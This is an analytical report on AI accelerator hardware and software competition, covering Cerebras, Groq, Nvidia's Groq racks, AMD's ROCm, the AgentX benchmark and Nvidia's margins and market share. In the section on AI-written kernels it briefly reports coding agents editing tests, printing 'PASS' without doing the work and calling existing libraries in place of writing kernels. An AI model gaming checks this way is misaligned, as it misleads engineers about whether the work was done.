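Cerebras is growing quickly from a small base. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports adjusted revenue of $230.9 million for the third quarter, up 70% in a year, and $26 billion of unfilled orders, a significant portion of them from OpenAI. If Bernstein's estimate is right, SK hynix earned about 33 times as much from HBM alone in that quarter. Two related customers in Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and a university, provided around 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have since signed deals, but the backlog grew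 by only about $1 billion over the quarter. This suggests that the newest deals are small or that the backlog doesn't yet include most of their value.

Even at OpenAI, Cerebras accounts for only a small share of planned computing capacity. OpenAI has also agreed to 10 gigawatts of accelerators with Broadcom, according to Tom's Hardware, and Peake lists a 6-gigawatt commitment to AMD. Cerebras's 750 megawatts are less than 5% of the three combined, and that total excludes Nvidia.

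### Groq and the fixed schedule

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq also kept weights in SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. Its first chip had about 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s.

More unusually, Groq removed nearly all the hardware that makes decisions while a program runs. The chip has no caches, and its cores don't compete for access to memory. Groq's compiler assigns every instruction and data transfer, including transfers between chips, to a particular clock cycle, so a chip never has to check whether its data has arrived. This lets hundreds of chips run a model together with very little waiting.

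Groq's compiler, like others that plan everything in advance, handles requests of varying length poorly, but the chip's limited memory capacity was the bigger drawback. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would fill 153 of these chips, leaving no room for KV caches.

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire Ross and many of his colleagues. Peake calls the deal an acquihire, meaning the staff were a large part of what Nvidia wanted. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the resulting product, a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, which it planned to make available in the second half of the year. The Daily News' *Key AI Hardware Announcements from the Hot Chips Conference* also includes the rack.

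Nvidia lists 256 chips per LPX rack, each with 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. Samsung makes them, so they need neither TSMC nor HBM. An LPX rack has about 24 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin rack but less than a hundredth of its memory, 128 gigabytes against 20.7 terabytes. Nvidia therefore uses the two together and divides the work inside each layer of the model:

1. Rubin processes the prompt and stores the KV cache in its HBM.
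2. For each new token, Rubin carries out the layer's attention step, which has to read the cache, and sends the result to the LPX.
3. The LPX does the feed-forward step, which multiplies the result by another set of weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, these weights are the experts.
4. The LPX sends its answer back to Rubin, which starts on the next layer.

This division suits both memories. The KV caches grow, so they get HBM's capacity, while the feed-forward weights have a fixed size and serve all users. Patel and Singh put the feed-forward weights at about two-thirds of a dense model's parameters, and the share is higher in models with many experts. Storing a trillion such weights at 4 bits would take 1,000 LPX chips, or about four racks.

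The drawback is that this design requires a lot of communication. A model with 80 layers needs 160 transfers for each token. If each transfer took 2 microseconds, together they would take 0.32 milliseconds, nearly a third of the time available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second.

Cerebras is also combining its wafers with other companies' chips. It planned to start production of a system with AMD by the end of 2026 and one with Amazon in early 2027, and it says either can increase throughput up to fivefold. In both systems, the wafers handle only decode. Xie and colleagues see the CS-4's new network module as a way to split attention from the feed-forward step, as Nvidia's systems do. Like OpenAI, they object to separate prefill and decode chips because buyers must fix the ratio of the two when ordering systems meant to last five years or more.

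### Graphcore

Graphcore, a British startup, also relied on SRAM but did not succeed. Its second chip, released in 2020, had 1,472 cores and about 900 megabytes of SRAM, divided among the cores. The cores computed at the same time, waited for the slowest one to finish, exchanged data and computed again. Graphcore left out HBM, partly because of its cost, and connected the chip to ordinary DRAM, which was far slower.

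This seemed reasonable when Graphcore was designing the chip. BERT-Large, then one of the biggest language models in common use, had 340 million parameters and took up 680 megabytes at 16 bits, so its weights fit on one chip. But OpenAI described GPT-3 a few weeks before the chip's launch. By Patel and Singh's figures, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits, which would fill about 390 of Graphcore's chips. A GPU with HBM could hold more than 40 times as much as one of these chips.

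Software made it harder for Graphcore to recover. The company had its own programming tools, and researchers with working GPU code needed a large gain in speed to justify switching. Graphcore's chips did well on some models with irregular calculations, but the market for those models was small.

Graphcore then ran short of money. It had raised about $700 million, but in 2022 it lost more than $200 million on revenue of $2.7 million. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought the company in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than it had raised.

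Graphcore's chips had too little memory for large models, but that probably doesn't explain the company's whole failure. Cerebras and Groq had the same shortage, and they were still in business when companies began to pay for fast decode in about 2024. Cerebras had the support of a customer, G42, until then. Graphcore had no comparable customer and had sold its chips largely for training, but with more funding it might have found the same market.

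### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla designed Dojo to train its cars' driving software on video. Its D1 chip had 354 cores, each with its own SRAM, for a total of about 440 megabytes. Tesla packed 25 of these chips into a "training tile" with 11 gigabytes of SRAM. Dojo also had some HBM, but on separate cards at the edge of the machine instead of beside each processor.

This was an odd fit for training, which needs more memory per weight than inference does. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every weight, including the weight's latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A model with only a billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes, not counting any video, which is more than a tile's SRAM can hold.

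Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave a different reason when he closed the Dojo project in August 2025. He said that "all paths converged to AI6", a planned Tesla chip for running models, so a separate training chip was no longer worthwhile. Tom's Hardware also reports that about 20 engineers had left to found a startup, DensityAI, and that the project's leader, Peter Bannon, departed. Tesla could buy Nvidia GPUs for training in the meantime. This evidence suggests that Dojo ended because Tesla was short of engineers and had a good alternative, not because the D1 chip didn't work.

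Tesla has since revived the project, and its new plans make the technical explanation more convincing, because a team that could choose freely and had already built the alternative has now chosen the common design. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reports that the Dojo 3 chip, which is still only a plan, will give up the SRAM-centred design for several chiplets with stacked HBM. The same roadmap moves Tesla's next car processor from a conventional package to one with several dies, according to 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026).

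### Newer challengers

Other companies have made the same change or started with HBM. SambaNova's early chips relied on SRAM and ordinary DRAM. Its SN40L, from 2023, added 64 gigabytes of HBM as a tier between the two. The chip's compiler places consecutive steps of a model next to each other, so data flows from one to the next without going back to memory. This saves bandwidth, but evidently not enough for the chip to do without HBM.

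| Chip | Main departure | HBM | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SambaNova SN40L | Steps of the model laid out across the chip | 64 GB | Deployed |
| d-Matrix Corsair | Multiplication inside SRAM arrays | None (256 GB of LPDDR5) | Launched 2024 |
| Etched Sohu | Circuits only for transformers | 144 GB | Announced 2024 |
| MatX One | Weights in SRAM, caches in HBM | Yes | Announced 2026 |
| Tesla Dojo 3 | None in memory | Yes | Planned |

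Etched keeps HBM but gives up flexibility. Its chip omits the circuits that let a GPU run other kinds of programs and uses the space for more matrix arithmetic. In 2024 the company forecast that a server with eight chips would generate a total of more than 500,000 tokens per second across many users on a 70-billion-parameter model. The extra arithmetic does little to speed up decoding for a single user. Models may also change too much for such a specialized chip, as they did when Google considered hardwiring convolution. In Kimi K3, three-quarters of the layers no longer use standard attention.

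MatX, whose founders came from Google, combines several ideas from its competitors. It plans to keep weights in SRAM for speed and KV caches in HBM for capacity, much as Nvidia does by pairing Rubin with the LPX, but in one chip. Its chip also uses a systolic array that can split into smaller ones, which should waste less work on small matrices. If the chip works as planned, it will avoid the 160 transfers between racks, though a large model's weights will still have to be spread across many chips.

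### Memory that computes

A more radical approach, called processing in memory, is to multiply numbers where they are stored. The many banks in a DRAM die can all read data at once, but only a fraction of that data can leave the die at any moment. This approach therefore puts small multipliers beside the banks. The processor sends the current token's numbers to the memory, each bank multiplies them by the weights it holds, and only the sums come back.

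Putting multipliers in DRAM chips suits decode for one user. It is much less useful for prefill or large batches, because factories optimise DRAM processes for storage, which makes the multipliers slow and bulky. The multipliers also take up space that could store data. Samsung and SK hynix have both built working chips of this kind since 2021, but none of the eight leading accelerators uses them.

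D-Matrix does something similar with SRAM. Its Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM with multiplication circuits built into the arrays, plus slower LPDDR5 for larger models. The company plans to stack DRAM directly on the processor in its next product, which would add memory capacity without HBM.

Patel and Singh consider processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory bottleneck, but expect it to work alongside other accelerators rather than replace them. They think light-based and brain-inspired chips are further away and not ready for production use on the largest models.

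### Was the common design better, or just better funded?

In 2024 Babbage predicted that most of the new architectures would fail and that the survivors would be those that could avoid competing directly with Nvidia. This has held up well so far, but there are two possible explanations. Matrix units with HBM may simply be best for most work, or Nvidia and the largest cloud companies may have had the money to make their designs succeed and reserved the supplies that others needed.

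The argument that a shortage of HBM and CoWoS should help Cerebras and the Groq chips, which need neither, is weaker than it looks. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts that long waits for GPUs had created an opportunity to sell hardware. But 证券时报 reported that the company's hardware revenue fell in the third quarter from a year earlier, and that all the growth came from renting out its machines. Cerebras may also lose some of its supply advantage because it depends on TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, some of which are being converted to 3 nanometres.

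Capital seems more important. It helps explain why Cerebras lasted and Graphcore didn't. Microsoft could afford a disappointing Maia 100 and Tesla could afford to restart Dojo, but a startup usually has enough money for only one or two chips. Some good designs may well have disappeared because their makers couldn't fund another attempt.

Still, money can't easily explain why SambaNova and Tesla added HBM after building chips that depended less on it, or why Cerebras and Nvidia now pair SRAM-based processors with HBM-based ones. Large models need a lot of memory per dollar, and SRAM can't provide it. For training, prefill and cheap decode in large batches, the common design probably won on its merits.

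Chips built for fast decode now look like a lasting second design. Nvidia, which had the least reason of any company to encourage an alternative to its GPUs, spent about $20 billion on one. Xie and colleagues also argue that premium-priced "fast modes" have shown that users will pay for quicker answers. But these chips do only part of the work, mostly in systems where HBM chips do the rest.

How large that part becomes depends on software and models. New software that keeps data moving through a GPU with fewer pauses can use more of HBM's bandwidth, which would reduce demand for SRAM chips. Changes in attention could increase it. If all 93 layers of Kimi K3 used linear attention, Cerebras could fit two layers on each wafer and would need 47 wafers instead of 59, however long the conversations were.

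## Does software still keep the chips apart?

Several layers of software connect a model to a chip, and developers wrote most of them for Nvidia's GPUs first. CUDA, the platform Nvidia has built over two decades, includes a programming language, ready-made kernels, debugging tools and software that coordinates thousands of GPUs. Nvidia's customers have added millions of lines of their own code. Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents called CUDA a major obstacle to the adoption of Trainium, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026).

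### From PyTorch to the chip

Most researchers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework in which the code for a matrix multiplication, `y = x @ w`, is the same for every chip. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and passes the operation to that device's backend.

On an Nvidia GPU, the backend usually calls cuBLAS, a library that picks a prewritten kernel suited to the size of the matrices. Developers can also have PyTorch compile the whole model with its Inductor compiler, which merges neighbouring steps and can generate kernels in Triton, a Python-based kernel language. Other compilers then turn the Triton code into machine code. When neither approach is fast enough, engineers write a kernel by hand. If several GPUs share the multiplication, the NCCL library combines their partial results.

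AMD's platform, ROCm, works in much the same way. Inductor and Triton also work on AMD GPUs, and AMD's kernel language, HIP, is nearly the same as CUDA C++. PyTorch even uses the device name "cuda" for AMD GPUs.

Outside users of Google's TPUs long had to go through JAX, Google's own framework, or a layer that translated PyTorch into JAX, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026). A new backend, TorchTPU, removes that layer. It converts the model to a standard format called StableHLO, which Google's XLA compiler turns into a TPU program. According to Google's *TorchTPU*, a developer should only have to change the device name to "tpu". In September TorchTPU was still in private beta, and Google planned to open-source it in October.

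Amazon has a similar project for Trainium, TorchNeuron, which it presented at PyTorch's October conference (PyTorch, 2026). Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) describes it as an important step, but notes gaps in the beta and the problem of models that rely on CUDA kernels.

| | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
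| PyTorch backend | CUDA | ROCm | TorchTPU | TorchNeuron |
| Compiler | Inductor, Triton | Inductor, Triton | XLA | Neuron compiler |
| Kernel languages | CUDA C++, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI |
| Communication | NCCL | RCCL, MoRI | XLA's collectives | Neuron's collectives |

The stacks are therefore converging at the framework level. A model that uses only standard PyTorch operations should soon run on all four with few changes, though its speed will depend on the kernels.

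### One multiplication on four chips

Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices, A and B, each 4,096 by 4,096 with 16-bit numbers. On all four chips it works through them in tiles, so that it can reuse each number while it is in fast memory:

```
for each tile of the result:
    total = 0
    for each step along the shared dimension:
        load one tile of A and one tile of B
        total = total + (tile of A × tile of B)
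    write total to memory
```

With 128 by 128 tiles, the result has 1,024 tiles, and each takes 32 steps. A step loads 64 kilobytes and does 2.1 million multiply-adds, so it uses each number 128 times. Engineers can reuse this loop from chip to chip, along with the tests that compare its output with a slower, trusted version, but they have to rework most of the rest.

The best tile shape differs from chip to chip. A GPU spreads the result tiles over its cores. If each core handles one tile at a time, the 256 cores of AMD's MI455X finish in exactly four rounds. Nvidia's Rubin has 224 cores and needs a fifth round with 96 cores idle, so another tile size would suit it better. Google's Ironwood TPU instead holds 256 by 256 weights at a time and can stream all 4,096 rows of input past them. Trainium3 holds 128 by 128 weights and takes at most 512 columns per instruction, so it needs 8,192 passes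 in total.

Memory management also differs between chips. A good kernel fetches the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that each MI455X core has 320 kilobytes of local memory, enough for the tiles of five steps. A core in Nvidia's Blackwell has 228 kilobytes, enough for three. A kernel that keeps four steps in memory would work on the MI455X but fail on Blackwell. Memory management can also greatly affect speed. One attention kernel for Ironwood fetched and processed data in blocks of the same size, which left little room to fetch ahead. After engineers made the processing blocks smaller, a small test model produced 49% more tokens per second.

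The last difference is synchronisation. The matrix unit mustn't start on a tile before all of it has arrived. In CUDA C++, the programmer usually makes some threads load data while others wait for a signal to compute. Triton's compiler arranges this automatically, which is a big part of why one Triton kernel can run on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, though often with different tile sizes. On Trainium, the matrix and vector engines each follow their own list of instructions, and the compiler adds the signals that make one wait for another. A missing wait can be hard to find, because the kernel may multiply old data and return a plausible but wrong answer.

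Convergence in hardware doesn't always make porting easier. AMD's MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and its caches are also arranged more like Nvidia's. But AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, used groups of 64, so AMD needs new versions of many of its own kernels. Nvidia, by contrast, kept Rubin's instruction set very close to Blackwell's. Convergence has already brought AMD one benefit, and others may follow. Shan and colleagues found that AMD has a matrix multiplication kernel for the MI455X that works with Nvidia's NVFP4 format, so some NVFP4 models may not need converting.

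The effort also depends on the model. Each attention head in GPT-OSS works with 64 numbers, which adds almost no overhead on an Nvidia GPU but limits attention to a quarter of the peak speed of Ironwood's matrix unit. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with suitable dimensions takes weeks to bring up on a TPU, while an unsuitable one needs new kernels before it can match a GPU.

### What AgentX measures

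Some of the best public evidence on the effect of software comes from AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis released in August 2026. It replays the requests that coding agents send to a model. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) explains that older tests, like the one OpenAI used for Jalapeño, sent single requests with no follow-up, so they mostly measured chips and kernels. The median AgentX request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, because a coding agent resends its whole history at every turn. A system can therefore skip most of prefill if it has kept the KV cache, but otherwise it must process the whole input again.

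SemiAnalysis recorded more than 8,000 sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and chose 393 for the benchmark. To protect privacy, it replaced the text with synthetic tokens that repeat wherever the original text did. The replay keeps the original pauses while the agent runs a tool (median 3.8 seconds) and the bursts of requests when it starts subagents, which happens in 44% of the sessions. SemiAnalysis repeats each hour-long measurement with different numbers of simultaneous sessions, because more sessions raise total output but slow each user down. The results form a curve of total output against speed per user, and the best-performing chip can differ from one part of the curve to another.

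The August results cover AMD's MI300X, MI325X and MI355X and Nvidia's GPUs from the H200 to the GB300. Rubin, the MI455X and Google's TPUs were to follow, so the results don't yet include any of the eight leading chips of 2026. They do compare serving engines, the programs that schedule requests, manage KV caches and call the kernels. The open-source engines vLLM and SGLang run on both companies' GPUs, while TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's engine and ATOM is AMD's.

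| Model | Software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens per second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM against SGLang and TensorRT-LLM | MI355X gives more per dollar than the GB300 on part of the curve |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM against vLLM | MI355X gives more per dollar than the GB300 at response times of 40 to 60 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang on the MI355X, vLLM on the B200 | About equal per dollar until 21 August, then the B200 ahead |
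| Qwen3.5 397B | SGLang on both | Nvidia more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user |

### Silicon or software?

According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, a token would still cost less on Nvidia even if AMD's chips were free and the operator paid only for power, hosting and other running costs. No discount on the chip could close the fivefold gap if running costs are more than a fifth of the total.

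Yet the same MI355X beats the GB300 on part of the curve when it runs ATOM. This strongly suggests that most of the gap comes from SGLang's support for AMD, though it doesn't show that ATOM closes all of it, because the two results use different measures. The fivefold gap is in output speed after the first token, while the ATOM result uses a measure that includes the wait for that token. SemiAnalysis calls that measure experimental and says it heavily penalises slow starts, which some of Nvidia's entries have in exchange for faster output.

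A dashboard page from SemiAnalysis gives a less dramatic picture of GLM 5.3, with Nvidia's B300 as the comparison:

| Speed for each user | MI355X throughput, relative to B300 | Cost per million tokens, MI355X | Cost per million tokens, B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three | 95% | $0.024 | $0.034 |
| Middle | 79% | $0.052 | $0.061 |
| Highest of three | 62% | $0.094 | $0.088 |

These figures imply a cost of about $1.50 per hour for the MI355X and $2.25 for the B300. AMD's chip therefore produces cheaper tokens if it is less than a third slower. Its software keeps it within that margin at the two lower speeds but not at the highest.

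Other results also show software greatly changing performance on the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that a single change to vLLM raised the MI355X from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens per second per user. AMD (2026) reports an improvement of more than 100 times on DeepSeek V4 in under a month, though a gain that large reflects how badly the model ran at first at least as much as how well it ran afterwards. The B200 has led on the same model since Nvidia and the startup Inferact made a round of improvements to vLLM. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the MI355X falls behind at high throughput, despite having 1.5 times as much memory, because AMD hasn't optimised the kernels for that case.

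Nvidia's chips have similar problems when nobody has tuned the software. Kimi K3 is too big for one B200 server, and vLLM couldn't at first combine speculative decoding with the method that splits the model across servers. This left the B200 well behind the MI355X. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's older H200 struggles to serve the model at all, partly for lack of tuned kernels. Some of Nvidia's software advantage therefore comes from engineers' current tuning work, which is usually on its newest chips.

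The first outside results for TorchTPU fit this pattern. Ibarra and colleagues tested Ironwood on Qwen3.5 with 8-bit numbers and the older kind of single request. At 100 tokens per second per user, they estimated that it cost $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for the B200. Achieving this result took hundreds of hours of engineering for one model. Nvidia still led when its GPUs used 4-bit numbers or were split into separate groups for prefill and decode, which the public TPU software didn't yet handle well.

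NVIDIA has published its own AgentX results for Rubin, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. In these results, Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. As with Jalapeño's largest leads, the ratio is probably that high because the GB300 is close to its top speed at that rate, so it is a poor guide to the average gain.

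### Kernels written by AI

If software is what separates the chips, making it easier to develop should narrow the gap between them, and AI is now making kernels easier to develop. OpenAI reports that AI-written attention and mixture-of-experts kernels for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports Anthropic's claim that it got prompt processing for one model working on the MI355X in about three days, with Claude Mythos Preview writing almost all the kernels. This had previously taken up to 12 months. Prompt processing, or prefill, is only part of a serving system, and both companies were describing their own models. Jeremy Nixon, founder of the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that coding agents had built a CUDA-like set of software for d-Matrix's chips in 10 hours.

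An earlier study, MultiKernelBench (Wen and colleagues, 2025), tested how well seven language models wrote kernels for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei's processors. The models did worse on platforms that were rarer in their training data, which would have helped Nvidia. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, and Jalapeño's kernels show that they can write for a chip with no public code. Axon, the search tool for Trainium, partly avoids the problem of scarce training data because it works from a description of the chip's instructions, though only for chips of a similar design.

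AMD has built its own tools for this work. An agent called GEAK writes and tunes kernels. Hyperloom runs a model, finds the slowest kernels, gives them to GEAK and keeps a new version only if the whole service gets faster. Shan and colleagues report that one rewritten kernel improved a service on the MI355X by about 22%. Kernels that multiply the weights of many experts at once improved by only about 10%.

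Checking the results was harder than generating the kernels. Some agents tried to edit the tests, print "PASS" without doing the work, or call an existing library instead of writing a new kernel. GEAK itself at one point timed the old kernel instead of the new one. AMD's engineers had to build defences against each of these problems. 徐冰, who founded the AI software startup INT21, told Business Insider that AI-generated code still needs to be verified and optimised.

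### From kernels to serving systems

People who think CUDA's advantage is ending can also point to the shift from training to inference. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean chip startup, argues that companies running finished models care mainly about profit and will choose software that works on many chips. He thinks CUDA no longer determines which chips they use. His company sells a competing chip, but his argument fits the evidence on kernels. A company that serves one model to millions of users can afford to port it, and agents have made porting much cheaper.

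Nvidia replies that inference with agents needs more optimisation across the whole system. Shan and colleagues largely agree, although they think coding agents weaken Nvidia's old software advantage. They no longer consider AMD's software broken, and now think AMD has a good chance against Nvidia. But they say that while AMD was catching up on single servers, the competition moved to systems in which many GPUs share the work.

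Such a system needs more than fast kernels, and AgentX shows two problems that a test of a single kernel would not reveal. In one test, ATOM at first reused only 5.6% of the input it had already processed. It usually found the right KV cache but had deleted a small piece of data needed to continue from it, so it computed everything again. Once developers kept that piece, reuse rose to 96%. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's software lacked a function for copying many blocks of memory at once, so vLLM had to move KV caches between the GPU and the server's main memory piece by piece. This was so slow that none of AMD's best results on MiniMax M3 used main memory for KV caches.

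Large mixture-of-experts models add a further difficulty, because they run best when operators spread the experts over many GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight cuts the number on each GPU from 32 to four, which frees memory for KV caches and gives each expert more tokens to process at once. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the throughput per GPU from this method on a related model. Open software for Nvidia's GPUs has combined it with separate prefill and decode since early 2024, while the first public AMD versions date from January 2026. In July 2026 no part of the software for the MI455X supported it yet, although it should help most on that chip's 72-GPU rack.

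Errors are also harder to find in these systems. One bug on AMD GPUs made DeepSeek-R1 write fluent text but score zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed it in June, but a month later the score still fell from 94% to about 80% when a server handled exactly 64 requests at once. Nvidia's software has serious bugs too. Faulty kernels in TensorRT-LLM crashed five of seven AgentX runs before developers disabled those kernels.

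The gap in serving systems is also narrowing. AMD needed months to match Nvidia on DeepSeek-R1 with separate prefill and decode, but it had a 4-bit version of MiniMax M3 running that way on the day the model was released. In June Nvidia's engineers accepted AMD's code into NIXL, a library that moves KV caches between GPUs, and PyTorch 2.15 added support for NIXL in October. AgentX has led to more than 70 proposed changes to open-source serving software, many of them for AMD.

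Both positions seem right, but for different users. For a company with its own serving software and a few very large models, CUDA is now a much smaller obstacle than it was a year ago. A company that downloads a new open model and a standard engine still gets much more from Nvidia. ATOM doesn't help that second company much. Quilici and colleagues say that most AI labs won't use ATOM in production until it gains many missing features.

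How long the software gap lasts may depend on whether coding agents become as good at improving serving systems as they are at improving kernels. An agent can test a kernel quickly on one chip, but a fault in a serving system may appear only after an hour of traffic on dozens of chips. AMD is short of chips for such tests. According to Shan and colleagues, its engineers complain most about a lack of stable clusters. Each engineer may also now run dozens of agents that all need GPUs. AMD expected to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal development in the second half of 2026. Even then, it would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers, who also use coding agents.

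## Has convergence weakened Nvidia or lowered prices?

If other companies' chips can do the same work as Nvidia's, Nvidia should find it harder to charge high prices. In the simplest model of price competition, which Joseph Bertrand published in 1883, two firms sell identical goods and either could supply the whole market. Whenever one charges more than its costs, the other can charge slightly less and take every customer, so the price ends up close to cost.

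Real chips aren't identical, so some customers stay when a seller raises its price. The price that earns such a seller the most profit gives it a margin of

$$\frac{P-c}{P}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where P is the price, c is the cost of making one more chip and ε is the percentage of its sales that the seller would lose by charging 1% more. A margin of 75% corresponds to an ε of 1.33. If close substitutes pushed ε up to 4, the margin would drop to 25%. Convergence should therefore lower margins and lead to more switching, as long as the rivals can make enough chips for everyone who wants to switch.

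### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, roughly measures the left side of that formula. Nvidia's has barely changed in two years, even though its largest customers introduced several new chips of their own.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
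| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71–72% |

NVIDIA's November announcement gives the most recent results, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the forecast. Nvidia attributes the expected drop in its margin to memory prices, although the drop looks like the first sign of competition. Colette Kress, its finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told analysts in August that memory prices had risen more than the company expected. According to the transcript, FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she expected the margin to settle at 72 to 73% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), after Nvidia's price increases take effect. Nvidia probably wouldn't be raising its prices if it were losing customers to cheaper substitutes.

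Nvidia's margin can fall without reducing its profit per chip. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If memory adds $5 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by $5, it still earns $75, but its margin falls from 75% to 71.4%.

Nvidia's share price is currently a poor guide to competition. It fell by more than 36% in a month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), but the chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during that month. Nvidia then raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

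### What buyers pay

Nvidia told investors in August that it can earn about $18 billion from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. The increase from Blackwell to Rubin is 60%. Buyers also get more computing from each gigawatt. Rubin has 1.4 to 1.8 times the peak 4-bit speed per watt of the GB300, the last Blackwell chip, and 1.7 to 2.1 times the memory bandwidth per watt, depending on which end of Rubin's power range is right.

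Dividing one by the other gives a change of −11% to +13% in the price of peak speed and a fall of 4 to 25% in the price of bandwidth. This calculation is rough because the $40 billion also covers CPUs, more networking and Groq racks that many buyers won't want. Still, a new generation of chips would normally lower the price of computing much more.

Rental prices have also risen. SemiAnalysis put a one-year rental of an H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, at about $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Old chips usually get cheaper to rent as faster ones arrive, so a 38% increase in five months suggests a severe shortage. Kress said in August that every cloud's Nvidia chips were fully in use, so a large drop in rental prices since March seems unlikely.

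Better software and newer chips can lower the cost of a token even while the hourly price of using a given chip rises. But those savings come from technical progress, which would have happened even without close substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

### How large is Nvidia's share?

Broadcom, the leading design partner for custom chips, is growing faster than Nvidia. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August, up 221% from a year earlier, and forecast $21.7 billion for the next quarter. It will report the actual figure on 9 December (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%*, 2026). The table uses the forecast, and the earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates.

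| | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, data centres | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion | $56.4 billion |
| Broadcom, AI chips | $6.5 billion | $21.7 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Nvidia's share of the two | 89% | 83% | |

Nvidia lost six percentage points of share but still took almost four-fifths of the growth. Measuring share by revenue makes custom chips look less important than they are, because Nvidia's revenue includes the memory in its GPUs, while Broadcom's customers get their memory elsewhere. According to *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's figure in the August quarter, or about $12.2 billion. Networking made up most of the rest.

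Unit shares, by contrast, can understate Nvidia's share of computing power. Amazon's cloud division is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, while Morgan Stanley expects 2 million Trainium3 chips in 2027 alone. If half of the GPUs arrive in 2027 and all of those are Rubins, Nvidia would have 33% of Amazon's new accelerators by number but 78% by peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. That is well below Nvidia's share by revenue, which is consistent with customers paying more for the same computing power from Nvidia.

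The best evidence that substitutes have had some effect is that Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies, which can design their own chips, has grown more slowly than its revenue from other data-centre customers. The largest cloud companies brought in $60.1 billion in the October quarter. Revenue from the other customers was $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year, according to secwatch.observer. These figures imply that revenue from the largest cloud companies grew by about 71%.

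But some of the other customers rent their GPUs to the big cloud companies, so part of the difference is only a change in who owns the hardware. Nvidia also decides who gets scarce chips. The pattern reversed in the most recent quarter, when revenue from the big cloud companies rose 23% on the previous quarter and revenue from the others rose 19%.

### Buyers with several kinds of chip

The largest AI companies no longer depend on a single kind of accelerator. OpenAI's announced plans add up to almost 29 gigawatts:

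| Supplier | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 12 | 42% |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chips) | 10 | 35% |
| AMD | 6 | 21% |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | 3% |

These plans cover different periods, and OpenAI may not carry all of them out. Anthropic spreads its work at least as widely. Besides its million or more Trainium chips, it agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. A month later it committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

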